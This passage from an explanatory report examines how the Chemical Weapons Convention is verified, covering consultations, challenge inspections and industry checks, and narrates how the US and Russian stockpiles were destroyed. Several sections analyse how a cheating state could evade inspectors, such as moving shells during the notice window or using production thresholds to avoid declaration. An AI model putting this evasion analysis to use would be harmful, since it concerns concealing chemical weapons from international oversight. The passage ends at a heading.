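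But the government that hid the shells also writes the declaration about the plant, and could declare 50 tonnes there too. Or it could give the true figure and claim the army fired 500 shells in tests in the 1970s. Article III does not require a state to list weapons it used up or destroyed before joining, so even an honest country's production may far exceed its stock. UNSCOM faced the same difficulty in Iraq and went to foreign suppliers for independent figures.

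If the government later admits to having the shells, or a new government finds them, Article IV requires the country to report, secure and destroy them. Otherwise, another member has to raise the matter.

### Asking for an explanation

Article IX of the treaty text published by the OPCW encourages members to settle doubts by talking to each other first. One member can ask another about an apparent breach, and that member must answer within ten days with enough information to resolve the question. A member can also send its request through the Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours, and the reply is again due within ten days. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine the available evidence. The member that made the request can then ask for a special session of the Council and, if it still has doubts after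 60 days, a special session of the Conference.

The consultation procedure could draw out an admission or a contradiction. But a government that denies having a shed can keep denying it, and the procedure gives no one the right to go and look.

### Challenge inspections

Any member can request a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. Gade (2013), who was the OPCW's chief chemical weapons inspector for nearly a decade, calls challenge inspections the Convention's most significant aspect.

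A member requesting an inspection sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must explain its suspicion, provide the information behind it and identify the site, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second. Inspectors therefore cannot use the procedure to search a whole country, because the member has to know roughly where the site is before it asks.

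The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 out of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. The accused and the accuser take no part in this vote.

After that, the annex sets a limit in hours for each step:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours or more before the team lands | the country learns which site the team will inspect |
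| by 12 hours after landing | the country starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| by 36 hours after landing | the team reaches the boundary of the site |
| by 108 hours after landing | the team gets inside |
| up to 84 hours | the inspection, unless both sides agree to extend it |

After the team reaches the boundary, it and the country spend most of the wait before entry negotiating where the boundary runs and what the team may see. Including the notice period, the country has up to five days before it must let anyone in.

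The first day may matter most, because up to 24 hours can pass between the notice and when the country must start recording vehicles. A mustard shell weighs around 45 kg, so 500 weigh about 22 tonnes, which two lorries could take away in one night. The requesting country might see the lorries by satellite, and if any shells had leaked, the inspectors might find traces of mustard in the soil or on the walls. If no shells had leaked and clouds had blocked the satellite's view, the inspectors might find only an empty shed.

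Inside the site, the country must allow as much access as it can, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, switch off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to enter only some of the buildings, which they choose. If only one of 100 identical sheds held anything relevant, a team allowed to choose 20 would have a one in five chance of entering it, unless the team had better information. The country must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything it keeps closed contains nothing relevant.

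The team's final report goes to all members, and the Council decides whether there was a breach. The Council also considers whether the request was an abuse. If it was, the Council may consider making the requesting country pay some of the cost.

No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed targets in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

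The rules may discourage governments from requesting a challenge inspection. The accuser has to share its evidence, which may expose how its intelligence services obtained it. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the weapons have already been moved, the accused government can cite their report in its defence. Although no government has used the procedure, it may still deter cheating, since a government hiding weapons can never be sure that another has not found them. It probably deters less with each decade that passes without a request.

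### Production plants and the chemical industry

A country could also destroy its whole stockpile and later make a new one. To guard against this, the Convention first requires each member to close its chemical weapons production plants within 90 days. The member disconnects the equipment, blocks the pipes with metal plates, and cuts the roads and railways that could carry heavy loads. Inspectors visit within the next 30 days to confirm that production has stopped. The member must then demolish the buildings and equipment or get permission to convert the plant to peaceful use. A converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons production than an ordinary factory that handles no Schedule 1 chemicals.

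Ordinary factories are the harder problem because some could make agents or precursors. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, the Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules, based on their toxicity, past use in chemical warfare and commercial value. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2 and phosgene in Schedule 3.

Members must also list factories that make over 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, or over 30 tonnes a year of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are elements found in many agents. According to a US government rule, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the aim is to identify plants that could produce agents or their precursors.

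Inspectors visit some of these sites to check that the work matches the declaration and, above all, that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. The OPCW's normal programme is 241 industry inspections a year, but it planned only 200 for each of 2024 and 2025.

Inspections of chemical companies' plants are much lighter than those at a weapons depot, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and most have never made a weapon. For Schedule 3 plants and the other listed factories, the OPCW gives five days' notice and stays no longer than 24 hours unless the country agrees. The inspectors also need the country's agreement to send samples to an outside laboratory.

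The yearly limit on these visits to a country, for both groups combined, is three plus 5 per cent of the number of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 1,000 sites would reach that maximum, so each site could expect an inspection about once in 50 years on average. The Secretariat chooses sites partly at random, so a company cannot predict when it will be inspected, but one that breaks the rules is unlikely to be inspected in any given year.

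The thresholds also leave a gap. A factory that makes 25 tonnes a year of one ordinary sulfur compound, and no other chemicals that count toward the thresholds, does not have to be on the list. If it secretly switched to mustard for a few weeks, it would need to make only 2.5 tonnes to fill another 500 shells.

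## The American stockpile, 1990 to 2023

The United States had nearly 3.5 million chemical munitions, plus agent in bulk containers, at eight depots on the mainland and a ninth on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The Army began destroying them in 1990, seven years before the Convention took effect. It expected to finish within the decade but did not finish until July 2023.

### What the nine sites held

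The United States declared 27,770 tonnes of chemical agent to the OPCW, but American sources usually put the total at more than 30,000 tons. The two figures agree, because a US ton is 2,000 pounds, or 907 kg, which makes 27,770 tonnes about 30,600 US tons. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable on the Successful Destruction* (2023), an official confused the units and said that the country had destroyed over 30,000 metric tons, which is at least 8 per cent too high.

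The Army first revealed how much each depot held in 1996. Most of the quantities below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Army Reveals Its Arsenal of Chemicals*, and most of the dates come from the U.S. Army Chemical Materials Activity, which ran the destruction at seven of the nine sites. The figure for Deseret, the largest depot, is from StrategyPage's *The Great Poison Purge Plods On* (2012). The Johnston Atoll figure is an estimate based on its share of the stock, about 6 per cent.

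| Site | What it held | US tons | Agent tonnes | Method | Emptied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston Atoll | weapons from American bases abroad | about 1,900 | about 1,700 | incineration | 2000 |
| Aberdeen, Maryland | mustard in bulk containers | 1,624 | 1,473 | neutralisation | February 2006 |
| Newport, Indiana | VX in bulk containers | 1,269 | 1,151 | neutralisation | August 2008 |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | 123,000 munitions and containers of mustard and nerve agent | 3,849 | 3,492 | incineration | November 2010 |
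| Anniston, Alabama | 661,000 munitions with mustard and nerve agent | 2,253 | 2,044 | incineration | September 2011 |
| Umatilla, Oregon | 220,000 munitions and containers of mustard and nerve agent | 3,717 | 3,372 | incineration | October 2011 |
| Deseret, Utah | mustard, lewisite and nerve agents | 13,600 | 12,300 | incineration | January 2012 |
| Pueblo, Colorado | 780,000 mustard shells and mortar rounds | 2,613 | 2,370 | neutralisation | June 2023 |
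| Blue Grass, Kentucky | 101,000 shells and rockets with mustard, sarin and VX | 523 | 475 | neutralisation | July 2023 |

The figures for the sites add up to about 28,400 tonnes of agent, some 600 more than the United States declared. The difference is probably what the Army destroyed before the Convention took effect. *Chemical Weapons Disposal*, a 1995 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the share destroyed by then at 2 per cent, which would be about 570 tonnes.

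### Incineration

The Army chose incineration in the 1980s and built its first plant on Johnston Atoll. It later built four more, in Utah, Alabama, Oregon and Arkansas. Together the five incinerators destroyed about four fifths of the stockpile.

The plants took each shell apart and burned the parts separately. Machines removed the fuse and the explosive charge in a room built to contain an explosion. Other machines then drained the agent into a tank. One furnace burned the agent, a second burned the explosives, and a third heated the empty metal bodies until any residue had burned off. The exhaust gases passed through an afterburner, which burned anything left unburned by the furnaces, and then through cleaning equipment before they reached the chimney.

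M55 rockets needed different treatment because nobody could safely unscrew them. A machine punched holes in each rocket through its fibreglass shipping tube, drained the sarin or VX, and chopped up the rocket and tube together. The pieces, still containing explosive and propellant, dropped into the explosives furnace.

The Johnston Atoll plant (JACADS) destroyed weapons slowly at first. Environment Hawaii's *Over Budget and Behind Schedule, JACADS' Cost Now Exceeds $1 Billion* reports that by 1991 the Army had nearly doubled its estimate of the plant's lifetime cost, to $585 million, partly because of the slow pace.

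### Neutralisation

Neutralisation breaks the agent down with water and chemicals instead of fire. It was easiest at Aberdeen and Newport, where the agent was in bulk containers with no explosives attached. Workers drained the containers and mixed the mustard at Aberdeen with hot water, and the VX at Newport with hot water and sodium hydroxide. They then sent the wastewater to commercial treatment plants.

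At Pueblo, robots opened 780,000 munitions in sealed rooms, which people entered only for repairs and maintenance. According to the Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023), the robots pierced, drained and washed each shell, then baked it at 1,500 °F (just over 800 °C). The scrap metal then fell off a conveyor belt into an ordinary dumpster.

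The plant mixed the mustard with hot water and caustic soda, which turned it into a liquid called hydrolysate. This liquid contained thiodiglycol, which can be made back into mustard, so in a second stage the plant fed the hydrolysate to bacteria that digested it, much as a sewage works does. That left water, which the plant reused, and salt containing heavy metals, which went to landfill as hazardous waste.

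At Blue Grass, workers heated and stirred the nerve agents with water and caustic soda. The resulting liquid, called hydrolysate, was to be treated on site by supercritical water oxidation, in which water under great heat and pressure helps oxygen break down whatever is dissolved in it. Managers dropped this system in August 2020 because it had proved less safe than they intended. Lorries instead took the hydrolysate to a plant outside Port Arthur, Texas, which incinerated it. Kentucky residents had campaigned for years against burning the agent near their homes, and the hydrolysate, though far less toxic, was eventually burned near people in Texas.

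### Solid mustard and leaking rockets

The robots could not handle every munition. The mustard in some shells had solidified over the decades, so there was little to drain. Other shells had leaked, and the Army had sealed them inside a second container.

Destruction at Pueblo began in 2015 with problem munitions. Workers placed a few at a time in a thick steel vessel, where small explosive charges cut the shells open and chemicals then neutralised the mustard agent. Workers destroyed 951 munitions this way in two campaigns.

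For larger numbers of munitions, both sites bought static detonation chambers, a European design. An operator feeds in a whole munition, and the chamber heats it until it bursts or splits open. The heat destroys the agent, and the plant captures and cleans the gases. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022), which covers progress and costs at Pueblo and Blue Grass, describes a test in which one chamber destroyed at least 99.9999 per cent of a harmless substitute for nerve agent, leaving no more than a milligram per kilogram.

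The sarin rockets at Blue Grass were the last big problem. Staff X-rayed each one in its shipping tube to see whether the warhead was leaking, and sent the sound ones down a conveyor to the draining machines. The X-rays also showed heavily corroded rockets and cracked explosive charges. At the end of August 2022 the plant was averaging 38 rockets a day, and it needed to average 124 to finish by September 2023. The managers stopped the line briefly to apply what they had learned, and the average rose to 128.

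They also devised a way to avoid draining the worst rockets. In an earth-covered bunker, a machine cut the warhead from the motor, and workers sealed the warhead in a container with the sarin still inside. A detonation chamber next to the bunker then destroyed the warhead and sarin together. The motors, which held propellant but no agent, went to another chamber at Anniston.

### Why it took 33 years

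Most Americans knew little about the stockpile until 1968, when 5,600 sheep died on land next to an Army test site in Utah. The Army admitted that it had been testing VX at the site and that it stored chemical weapons in eight states. People who lived near the depots remembered this when the Army later told them its incinerators would be safe.

Congress ordered the destruction of the stockpile in 1985. One large plant might have been cheaper than nine, but it would have meant moving nerve agent across the country by road or rail. Moving it was so unpopular that the Army planned a plant at every depot, and in 1994 Congress banned the transport, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. From then on, each depot's stock had to stay there until a plant next to it was ready, and each plant needed its own environmental permits and its neighbours' acceptance.

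Many people living near the depots opposed incineration. Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker and Vietnam veteran, lived five miles from the Blue Grass depot when the Army announced in 1984 that it would burn nerve agent there. He and others asked what would come out of the chimney and felt they got no answers. They lobbied Congress and brought in experts who argued that the incinerators would emit toxins. Campaigners eventually kept incinerators out of Maryland, Indiana, Colorado and Kentucky.

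In 1996 Congress responded with a law requiring the Defense Department to test at least two alternatives to incineration for assembled weapons, meaning those that combine agent with explosives. The department tested six methods in 1999 and 2000 and found four good enough for a pilot plant. By 2003 it had chosen one for Pueblo and one for Blue Grass, with residents taking part in the choice. It then had to design and build plants of a kind nobody had built before. The main plant at Pueblo opened its first shell in September 2016, twenty years after the law, and the one at Blue Grass began work in January 2020.

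Both plants had further delays. Pueblo's main plant stopped for nine months from September 2017. The machines meant to cut open its mortar rounds raised safety concerns, so engineers replaced them in late 2022 with a version that sucked the mustard out. Colorado's regulators at first limited the new detonation chambers to half the rate achieved in tests, then raised the limit in stages as results came in. The pandemic made it harder to hire and keep skilled workers.

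Opposition to incineration explains only part of the delay. In 1985 the Army expected to empty every site by September 1994, but its own incinerators ran until January 2012. Ten years after Congress gave the order, the Army had built two incinerators, and only the one on Johnston Atoll, which had no town nearby, was working. GAO (1997) listed public fear of incineration, environmental procedures, new legal requirements and the alternative technologies as the main causes of delay and cost. Its 1995 report also mentioned technical problems.

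Officials and campaigners still differ in emphasis. At the 2023 briefing, a State Department official said that working closely with residents had made the process longer but also more successful. Williams told Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, that the main difficulty had been persuading the military to give up a method it had chosen without asking the public. Both views have some merit. The alternatives took longer, but much of the argument about them came after the Army had made its choice.

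### What it cost

The estimates rose from the start:

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | September 1994 |
| before April 1991 | $3.1 billion | April 1997 |
| April 1991 | $6.5 billion | 1999 |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | April 2004 |
| Outcome | about $42 billion | July 2023 |

The first and fourth rows come from GAO's 1995 testimony to Congress, and the costs in the other two estimates come from an earlier GAO report. The final figure is from The Salt Lake Tribune, which also gives a slightly lower starting figure of $1.4 billion. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) cites an estimate of around $40 billion by John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, a disarmament group. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, but far from all of it.

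Pueblo and Blue Grass held a tenth of the stock but accounted for about a third of the cost. In its 2022 report, the Defense Department put their total at $14.3 billion, including the cost of closing the plants, or $4.6 million for each US ton of agent. That leaves roughly $1 million a ton for the other seven sites. Blue Grass alone cost about $14 million a ton. The two sites cost more partly because they used new technology and partly because each weapon held little agent. A shell or mortar round at Pueblo held about 3 kg of mustard on average, so the robots had to open more than 300 to get a tonne.

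A cost-control law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a weapons programme goes far over budget. The programme for these two sites triggered the most serious level of warning in 2006 and again in 2010. Each time, the Pentagon reviewed it and certified that it should continue. Cancelling it was hardly an option, because the Convention obliged the United States to destroy the weapons and American law forbade sending them elsewhere.

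### The deadlines of 2007 and 2012

In April 2006, a year before the Convention's deadline, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that the United States could not destroy its whole stockpile even by 2012. That December the Convention's member states extended the American deadline to 29 April 2012 anyway, because the treaty allowed no later date.

By November 2011 the United States had destroyed 89 per cent of its Category 1 weapons and spent $23.7 billion, according to the *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties* by Robert Mikulak, the American ambassador to the OPCW (Mikulak, 2011). All the weapons that would remain after the deadline were at Pueblo and Blue Grass, where the plants were still under construction. Russia had considerably more left, and Libya was also going to miss the deadline because a breakdown and then a civil war had halted the work there.

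The treaty gave the other members no easy remedy. They could try to amend it or use Article XII, which allows the Conference to restrict or suspend the rights of a member that fails to correct a breach. Suspending the two countries with the largest stockpiles would not have sped up destruction, and might have made them less willing to cooperate. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a legal article, reports that the Executive Council did not consider Article XII a viable option.

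Instead, after two years of negotiation, the members adopted a decision that neither extended the deadline nor punished anyone for missing it (OPCW, *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012*, 2011). They told the three states to finish "in the shortest time possible", at their own expense and under continued inspection. Each state had to submit a detailed plan with a completion date it chose itself, and report its progress to every regular session of the Council and every year to the Conference. The Director-General would report separately, using what the inspectors had seen. Members of the Council would also visit the destruction plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

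The decision notes that the delay is unrelated to the three states' commitment to destroying their weapons, and it does not state that missing the deadline would break the treaty. The legal article classes this approach as an informal noncompliance procedure, a way of bringing a state back into compliance without formally accusing it.

### Iran's objection

The Council approved the draft by 39 votes to 1, and the Conference adopted it on 1 December 2011 by 101 to 1, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011). Iran cast the opposing vote both times. Its ambassador called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" and did not mention Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC’s 2012 Deadline*. Iran wanted the decision to recognise the breach, refer it to the United Nations and set a short,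 fixed period for destroying the remaining weapons. It also wanted a special conference to review progress. According to the American delegation, Iran also alleged that the United States was deliberately missing the deadline and meant to keep some of its weapons.

In *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran*, Mikulak (2011) said that the US government had been open about its difficulties since 2006, and that being late was not the same as secretly keeping weapons. He said the remaining stock was under OPCW verification and threatened nobody, and he called Iran's accusation "poppycock". The Council answered the complaint about timing by stating that the decision did "not provide for an open-ended timeline", because each state had to name a date.

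The treaty's plain wording supported Iran's objection, because it allowed no exceptions to the 2012 limit, yet the decision set no outer limit on the dates that the late states could choose. Sergey Batsanov, a former chief Soviet and Russian negotiator, told the Arms Control Association that the decision's wording showed that the delay had been noticed, but that the members had little desire to punish Moscow and Washington. He thought that Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons. In 2013 the non-aligned members and China, most of whom had accepted the decision, also expressed "serious concern" about the missed deadline in a joint statement published by the OPCW (2013).

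The United States destroyed all its declared chemical weapons, disproving the charge that it meant to keep them. It set a completion date of 30 September 2023, and Congress added a legal deadline of 31 December. (Rozei describes the September date as the result of two five-year extensions, but the Convention allowed only one.) According to a Pentagon official at the 2023 briefing, it was unclear as late as 2018 whether the plants would be done on time. They finished 12 weeks before the September date.

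### The last shell and the last rocket

On 22 June 2023, a detonation chamber at Pueblo destroyed the depot's last munition, a 155 mm mustard shell that the Army had sealed in an outer container. Irene Kornelly, who chaired the citizens' commission there, had followed the work for 30 years. She said that at first the military and the residents had not known whether they could trust each other.

Blue Grass destroyed its last M55 sarin rocket on 7 July. The same day, the OPCW published an announcement headlined "All declared chemical weapons stockpiles verified as irreversibly destroyed", in which it confirmed the destruction of the last weapon "from the stockpiles declared by all States Parties".

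The claim is carefully worded. "Verified" means that it relies on inspectors' work as well as the American government's statements, and "irreversibly" matches the treaty's definition of destruction. "Declared" limits the claim to the weapons governments had listed, and those lists may have been incomplete. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, also said that work remained, including recovering old and abandoned weapons and bringing the four remaining countries into the treaty.

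Some material at the two plants was still contaminated at the time of the announcement. The OPCW said it would keep monitoring the plants' closure and the disposal of their waste. At Blue Grass, that waste included drained rocket warheads with traces of VX, and the plant destroyed the last of these in September 2025.

On the day the last rocket was destroyed, President Biden also called on Russia and Syria to "admit their undeclared programs" (Biden, 2023, *Statement on Completing the Destruction of the United States Chemical Weapons Stockpile*). Both countries had already destroyed everything they had declared, so he was drawing attention to what their declarations might have left out.

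## The Russian stockpile, 1997 to 2017

Russia declared 39,967 tonnes of chemical agent, more than half of the world total, and at first could not afford to destroy it. The Convention entered into force for Russia on 5 December 1997, and Russia submitted its declaration in March 1998. At the time, it had no destruction plant built or under construction. It opened its first plant in December 2002 and destroyed its last shell in September 2017, nearly six years before the United States finished.

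### Seven sites

About four fifths of the stock was nerve agent. NTI's *Russia Declared Chemical Stockpile by Agent* (2014) lists 15,200 tonnes of V agent (mostly the Russian relative of VX, which OPCW documents usually call VX), 11,700 tonnes of sarin and 4,800 tonnes of soman. The blister agents were 7,355 tonnes of lewisite, 690 tonnes of mustard and 214 tonnes of a mixture of the two.

Russia kept these weapons at seven depots and built a destruction plant near each. The quantities below come from NTI's *Russia Declared Chemical Stockpile by Location* (2014). Most of the closing dates come from the OPCW's *Report of the Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2016), written after diplomats from the Council toured the Kizner plant. Interfax's *Russia completes scrapping chemical weapons* (2017) gives the year each plant opened.

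| Site | What it held | Agent tonnes | Opened | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorny, Saratov region | mustard and lewisite in bulk containers | 1,143 | December 2002 | December 2005 |
| Kambarka, Udmurtia | lewisite in bulk containers | 6,349 | around the start of 2006 | March 2009 |
| Maradykovsky, Kirov region | aircraft bombs and other air-dropped weapons, mostly nerve agent | 6,890 | September 2006 | autumn 2015 |
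| Leonidovka, Penza region | air-dropped weapons with nerve agent | 6,885 | 2008 | autumn 2015 |
| Shchuchye, Kurgan region | artillery munitions with nerve agent | 5,457 | March 2009 | autumn 2015 |
| Pochep, Bryansk region | air-dropped weapons with nerve agent | 7,498 | late 2010 | autumn 2015 |
| Kizner, Udmurtia | artillery munitions with nerve agent and lewisite | 5,745 | December 2013 | September 2017 |

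The bulk containers at Gorny and Kambarka held 19 per cent of the agent. The rest was in about 4.4 million munitions, according to Interfax's *About 4.4 mln chemical munitions destroyed in Russia over 15 years*. When the Kizner plant closed, the OPCW (2017) reported that almost 2.19 million of these munitions had been there. Kizner had about half of the munitions but only 14 per cent of the agent.

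The Convention's deadlines for Category 1 weapons count agent by weight, so Russia could meet them sooner by emptying large bombs before small shells. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006) reported that this was the Russian government's priority. But small shells are the easiest to steal. The Moscow Times' *Facility to Destroy Chemical Weapons Opens* reported that when the Shchuchye plant opened, US Senator Richard Lugar recalled a Russian major showing him that an 85 mm chemical shell would fit in a briefcase. Kizner, with its two million shells, was the last plant to start operating.

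### Money from abroad

The Russian government adopted a destruction programme in 1996, during an economic crisis. It spent about $16 million on the work in 2000 and planned to spend more than $640 million in 2006.

Other governments paid part of the bill. The US Congress had set up the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme in 1991 to help dismantle the weapons of the former Soviet Union, and in 1992 the United States agreed to help with the chemical stockpile. In 2002 the G8, a group of large industrial countries that then included Russia, launched a Global Partnership that brought in more donors. By April 2006, according to GAO, donors had committed almost $2 billion:

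| Donor | Committed, US$ million | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,039 | building the Shchuchye plant |
| Italy | 440 | building the Pochep plant |
| Germany | 234 | equipment for Gorny and Kambarka |
| United Kingdom | 141 | equipment and infrastructure at Shchuchye |
| Canada | 89 | a railway and equipment at Shchuchye |
| Others | 45 | mostly infrastructure and equipment at Shchuchye |

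(NTI was one of the smaller donors. It committed $1 million for a railway bridge.)

It is hard to tell what share of the total cost this covered. Two billion dollars was over a third of the $5.6 billion, or 160 billion roubles, that Russia then expected to need. But in 2016 Colonel-General Viktor Kholstov, who ran the Russian office for the Convention, told the visiting diplomats that foreign aid was 32.4 billion roubles, about 10 per cent of all costs. At the 2006 exchange rate that is only $1.1 billion. Donors may not have paid everything they committed, or Russia may have valued the donated equipment differently. Kholstov's figures also imply that the programme cost around 324 billion roubles, twice the original estimate. Up to a tenth of each plant's cost went on schools, clinics and other facilities for people living nearby.

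Before the United States would release money for the Shchuchye plant, the president had to certify that the plant was in the US national security interest. The defense secretary also had to certify, among other things, that Russia had allocated at least $25 million to destroying chemical weapons and had a practical plan for doing so. Some members of Congress had distrusted Russia's motives since the mid-1990s, according to NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview*. Congress froze the funding for two years, which delayed the start of construction from March 2001 to March 2003.

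More delays followed. An executive at the main Russian subcontractor embezzled millions of dollars, and the firm went bankrupt in 2005. The only bidder left for the main destruction building wanted $310 million, while the Pentagon had budgeted $71 million for it. When Russia reorganised its government in 2004, it closed the office that exempted imported equipment from tax, which stopped all shipments from the United States for months. The Pentagon had intended Shchuchye as a pilot plant to start destruction in Russia. By the time it opened, four other Russian plants had already started work, and Gorny's stockpile had been gone for three years.

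Russia let the American programme expire in 2013, saying that it could now pay for such work itself.

### Neutralisation in two stages

The Russian plants first neutralised the agent with chemicals and then treated the resulting liquid, called the reaction mass, rather than burning the agent directly as the American incinerators did.

At Kizner, workers brought the shells into the process building through airlocks and drained them. They mixed the sarin and soman with a solution of monoethanolamine in water, and used a different solution for VX and lewisite. They heated the empty shell bodies to remove any residue, let them cool, and then crushed them.

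At Maradykovsky, the first reaction took place inside the bomb. According to DefenceTalk, a military news site, workers poured the reagent into the casing and later drained out the reaction mass. They then rinsed the casing, cleaned it with flame and crushed it. With this method, workers did not have to drain live nerve agent, but they also had no drained agent to weigh, so any material balance would have had to rely on other measurements.

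In the second stage, the plants at Maradykovsky, Leonidovka and Pochep burned the reaction mass. Shchuchye's plant fixed it in bitumen, the black binder used in road surfaces. Kizner had furnaces for the liquid from nerve agents, but its managers planned to use bitumen for the liquid from lewisite, which contains arsenic that burning cannot destroy.

The American neutralisation plants also worked in two stages. Aberdeen, for example, sent its liquid to a DuPont chemical works in New Jersey, where bacteria broke it down.

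Once Russia started destroying its stockpile, it worked much faster than the United States. It destroyed an average of about 2,700 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2017, compared with about 860 for the United States between 1990 and 2023. In *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017), Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International attributes the gap partly to how the two countries stored their agents. He said Russia kept its agents in large tanks without explosives or propellants, while more of the American weapons contained explosives. The tanks can't explain much of the difference, because they held less than a fifth of the Russian stock, so the lack of explosives probably mattered more.

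Russia also opened its plants one processing line at a time, so workers could begin destroying weapons on the first line while builders finished the next. It spent less time on testing as well, taking six to nine months to test the systems at Kambarka, while American plants could take 16 to 18.

### The dispute over the end point

The Convention requires a state to convert its agents in an "essentially irreversible" way. After the first stage, very little nerve agent remained, but the reaction mass contained significant amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals, a class that includes precursors. Russia maintained that the weapon was already destroyed, while the United States maintained that Russia had to treat the reaction mass first.

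At the Executive Council's September 2007 session, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Chile joined the United States in supporting Director-General Rogelio Pfirter's earlier call for the second stage. Most other members showed little or no concern, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2007), a cable about the session from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague to Washington.

The definition affected where inspectors could go. Russia considered the reaction mass industrial waste, which it could send to an ordinary chemical works with no inspectors present. The United States considered any works that treated the mass part of the destruction process, so it had declared the DuPont works as part of its Aberdeen plant and opened it to the OPCW.

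That worried the Russians. In June 2003 Viacheslav Kulebyakin, a senior official at the Russian Munitions Agency, told American diplomats that Russia could not follow this precedent. It wanted to use several commercial plants, and its law allowed only six destruction facilities. *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, another cable, from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague, records the conversation.

The Americans replied that Russia had already settled the matter. Zinovy Pak, the agency's former head, had signed a memorandum promising that all the nerve agent would receive its final treatment at Shchuchye, and the release of $160 million in American aid depended on it. Kulebyakin said that Pak had signed it without telling anyone else. He said that moving the liquid thousands of kilometres to Shchuchye would cost billions of dollars, partly because Russia would have to lay new railway track around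 its towns. Another Russian diplomat said that President Vladimir Putin and the prime minister had dismissed Pak over the memorandum. The American delegation concluded that Russia did not intend to honour the memorandum and perhaps had never intended to.

The definition also affected whether Russia met its deadlines. By the end of April 2007 it had to destroy 20 per cent of its Category 1 stock, or about 7,990 tonnes. Gorny and Kambarka together held only 7,492 tonnes, and Kambarka would not be empty for another two years. Russia therefore needed to count bombs from Maradykovsky, and it reported that it had met the deadline. Yet five months later it was still testing Maradykovsky's incinerator, apparently with harmless liquids. Unless Russia had treated the reaction mass elsewhere, it had not met the deadline under the American definition, only under its own.

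In April 2007, the OPCW announced that its staff and Russia had agreed on the verification plan and facility agreement for Maradykovsky, and that both documents awaited the Council's approval (OPCW 2007). The plant had already been running under inspection for seven months. The United States held up the documents because they did not require the second stage. Russia responded by holding up American documents for Newport and Pine Bluff, although it had no specific objection to the Newport documents and only vague concerns about the Pine Bluff ones.

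The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2011) describes a compromise that the Technical Secretariat eventually found. Russia would still get credit for destroying agent after the first stage if it then destroyed the reaction mass under the Secretariat's supervision. The State Department confirmed that Russia was now treating the reaction masses, but still could not say whether it was meeting the Convention's criteria for destruction.

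Under the rule at Russian plants by 2016, a weapon counted as destroyed when agent made up less than 0.1 per cent of the reaction mass and workers had heat-treated the munition's body. A tonne of reaction mass could therefore still contain almost a kilogram of agent. The OPCW's published percentages for Russia measured progress through the first stage and did not show how much reaction mass still had to go through the second.

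### From 1 per cent to the last shell

Russia missed all four of the treaty's original deadlines for Category 1 weapons, and the other members granted it extensions:

| Share destroyed | Original deadline | Reached, by Russia's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | April 2000 | April 2003 |
| 20 per cent | April 2002 | April 2007 |
| 45 per cent | April 2004 | November 2009 |
| 100 per cent | April 2007 | September 2017 |

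It did better with the less dangerous categories, finishing Category 3 in 2001 and Category 2 in 2002.

In 2010 Russia announced that it would also miss the extended deadline of April 2012 and would need until 2015. It later moved its completion date to December 2020. The chairman of the defence committee in the Russian parliament's upper house told the visiting diplomats that the 2008 financial crisis had forced changes to the programme. Hamid Ali Rao, the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, blamed stricter regulations, which had required changes to the plants.

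Four plants finished within three months of each other in 2015, leaving only Kizner to finish. Pochep was done by early October, when Russia had destroyed about 92 per cent of its stock, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Destroyed in Russian Bryansk Region* (2015).

Diplomats from the Executive Council toured Kizner in April 2016, on one of the visits its members had agreed on in 2011. The plant was running, so they could not enter its toxic areas. They saw the control room, the airlocks where shells went in, and the area where the heated shell bodies cooled before crushing. Such a visit let other governments question the people in charge, but it could not verify quantities, which was the inspectors' job.

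Russian officials said that 2,826 tonnes remained. They expected to finish destroying the sarin shells that year and the soman and VX shells in 2017. The last 30,623 shells contained lewisite and needed a separate building, which was still under construction, so the officials planned to destroy them in 2018 and 2019.

That October the government decided to finish by December 2017 instead, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Destroy Its Chemical Arsenal Early* (2016). Kizner had been destroying about 100 tonnes a month before the diplomats' visit, and it averaged about 165 tonnes a month from then until it finished.

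### What the OPCW certified

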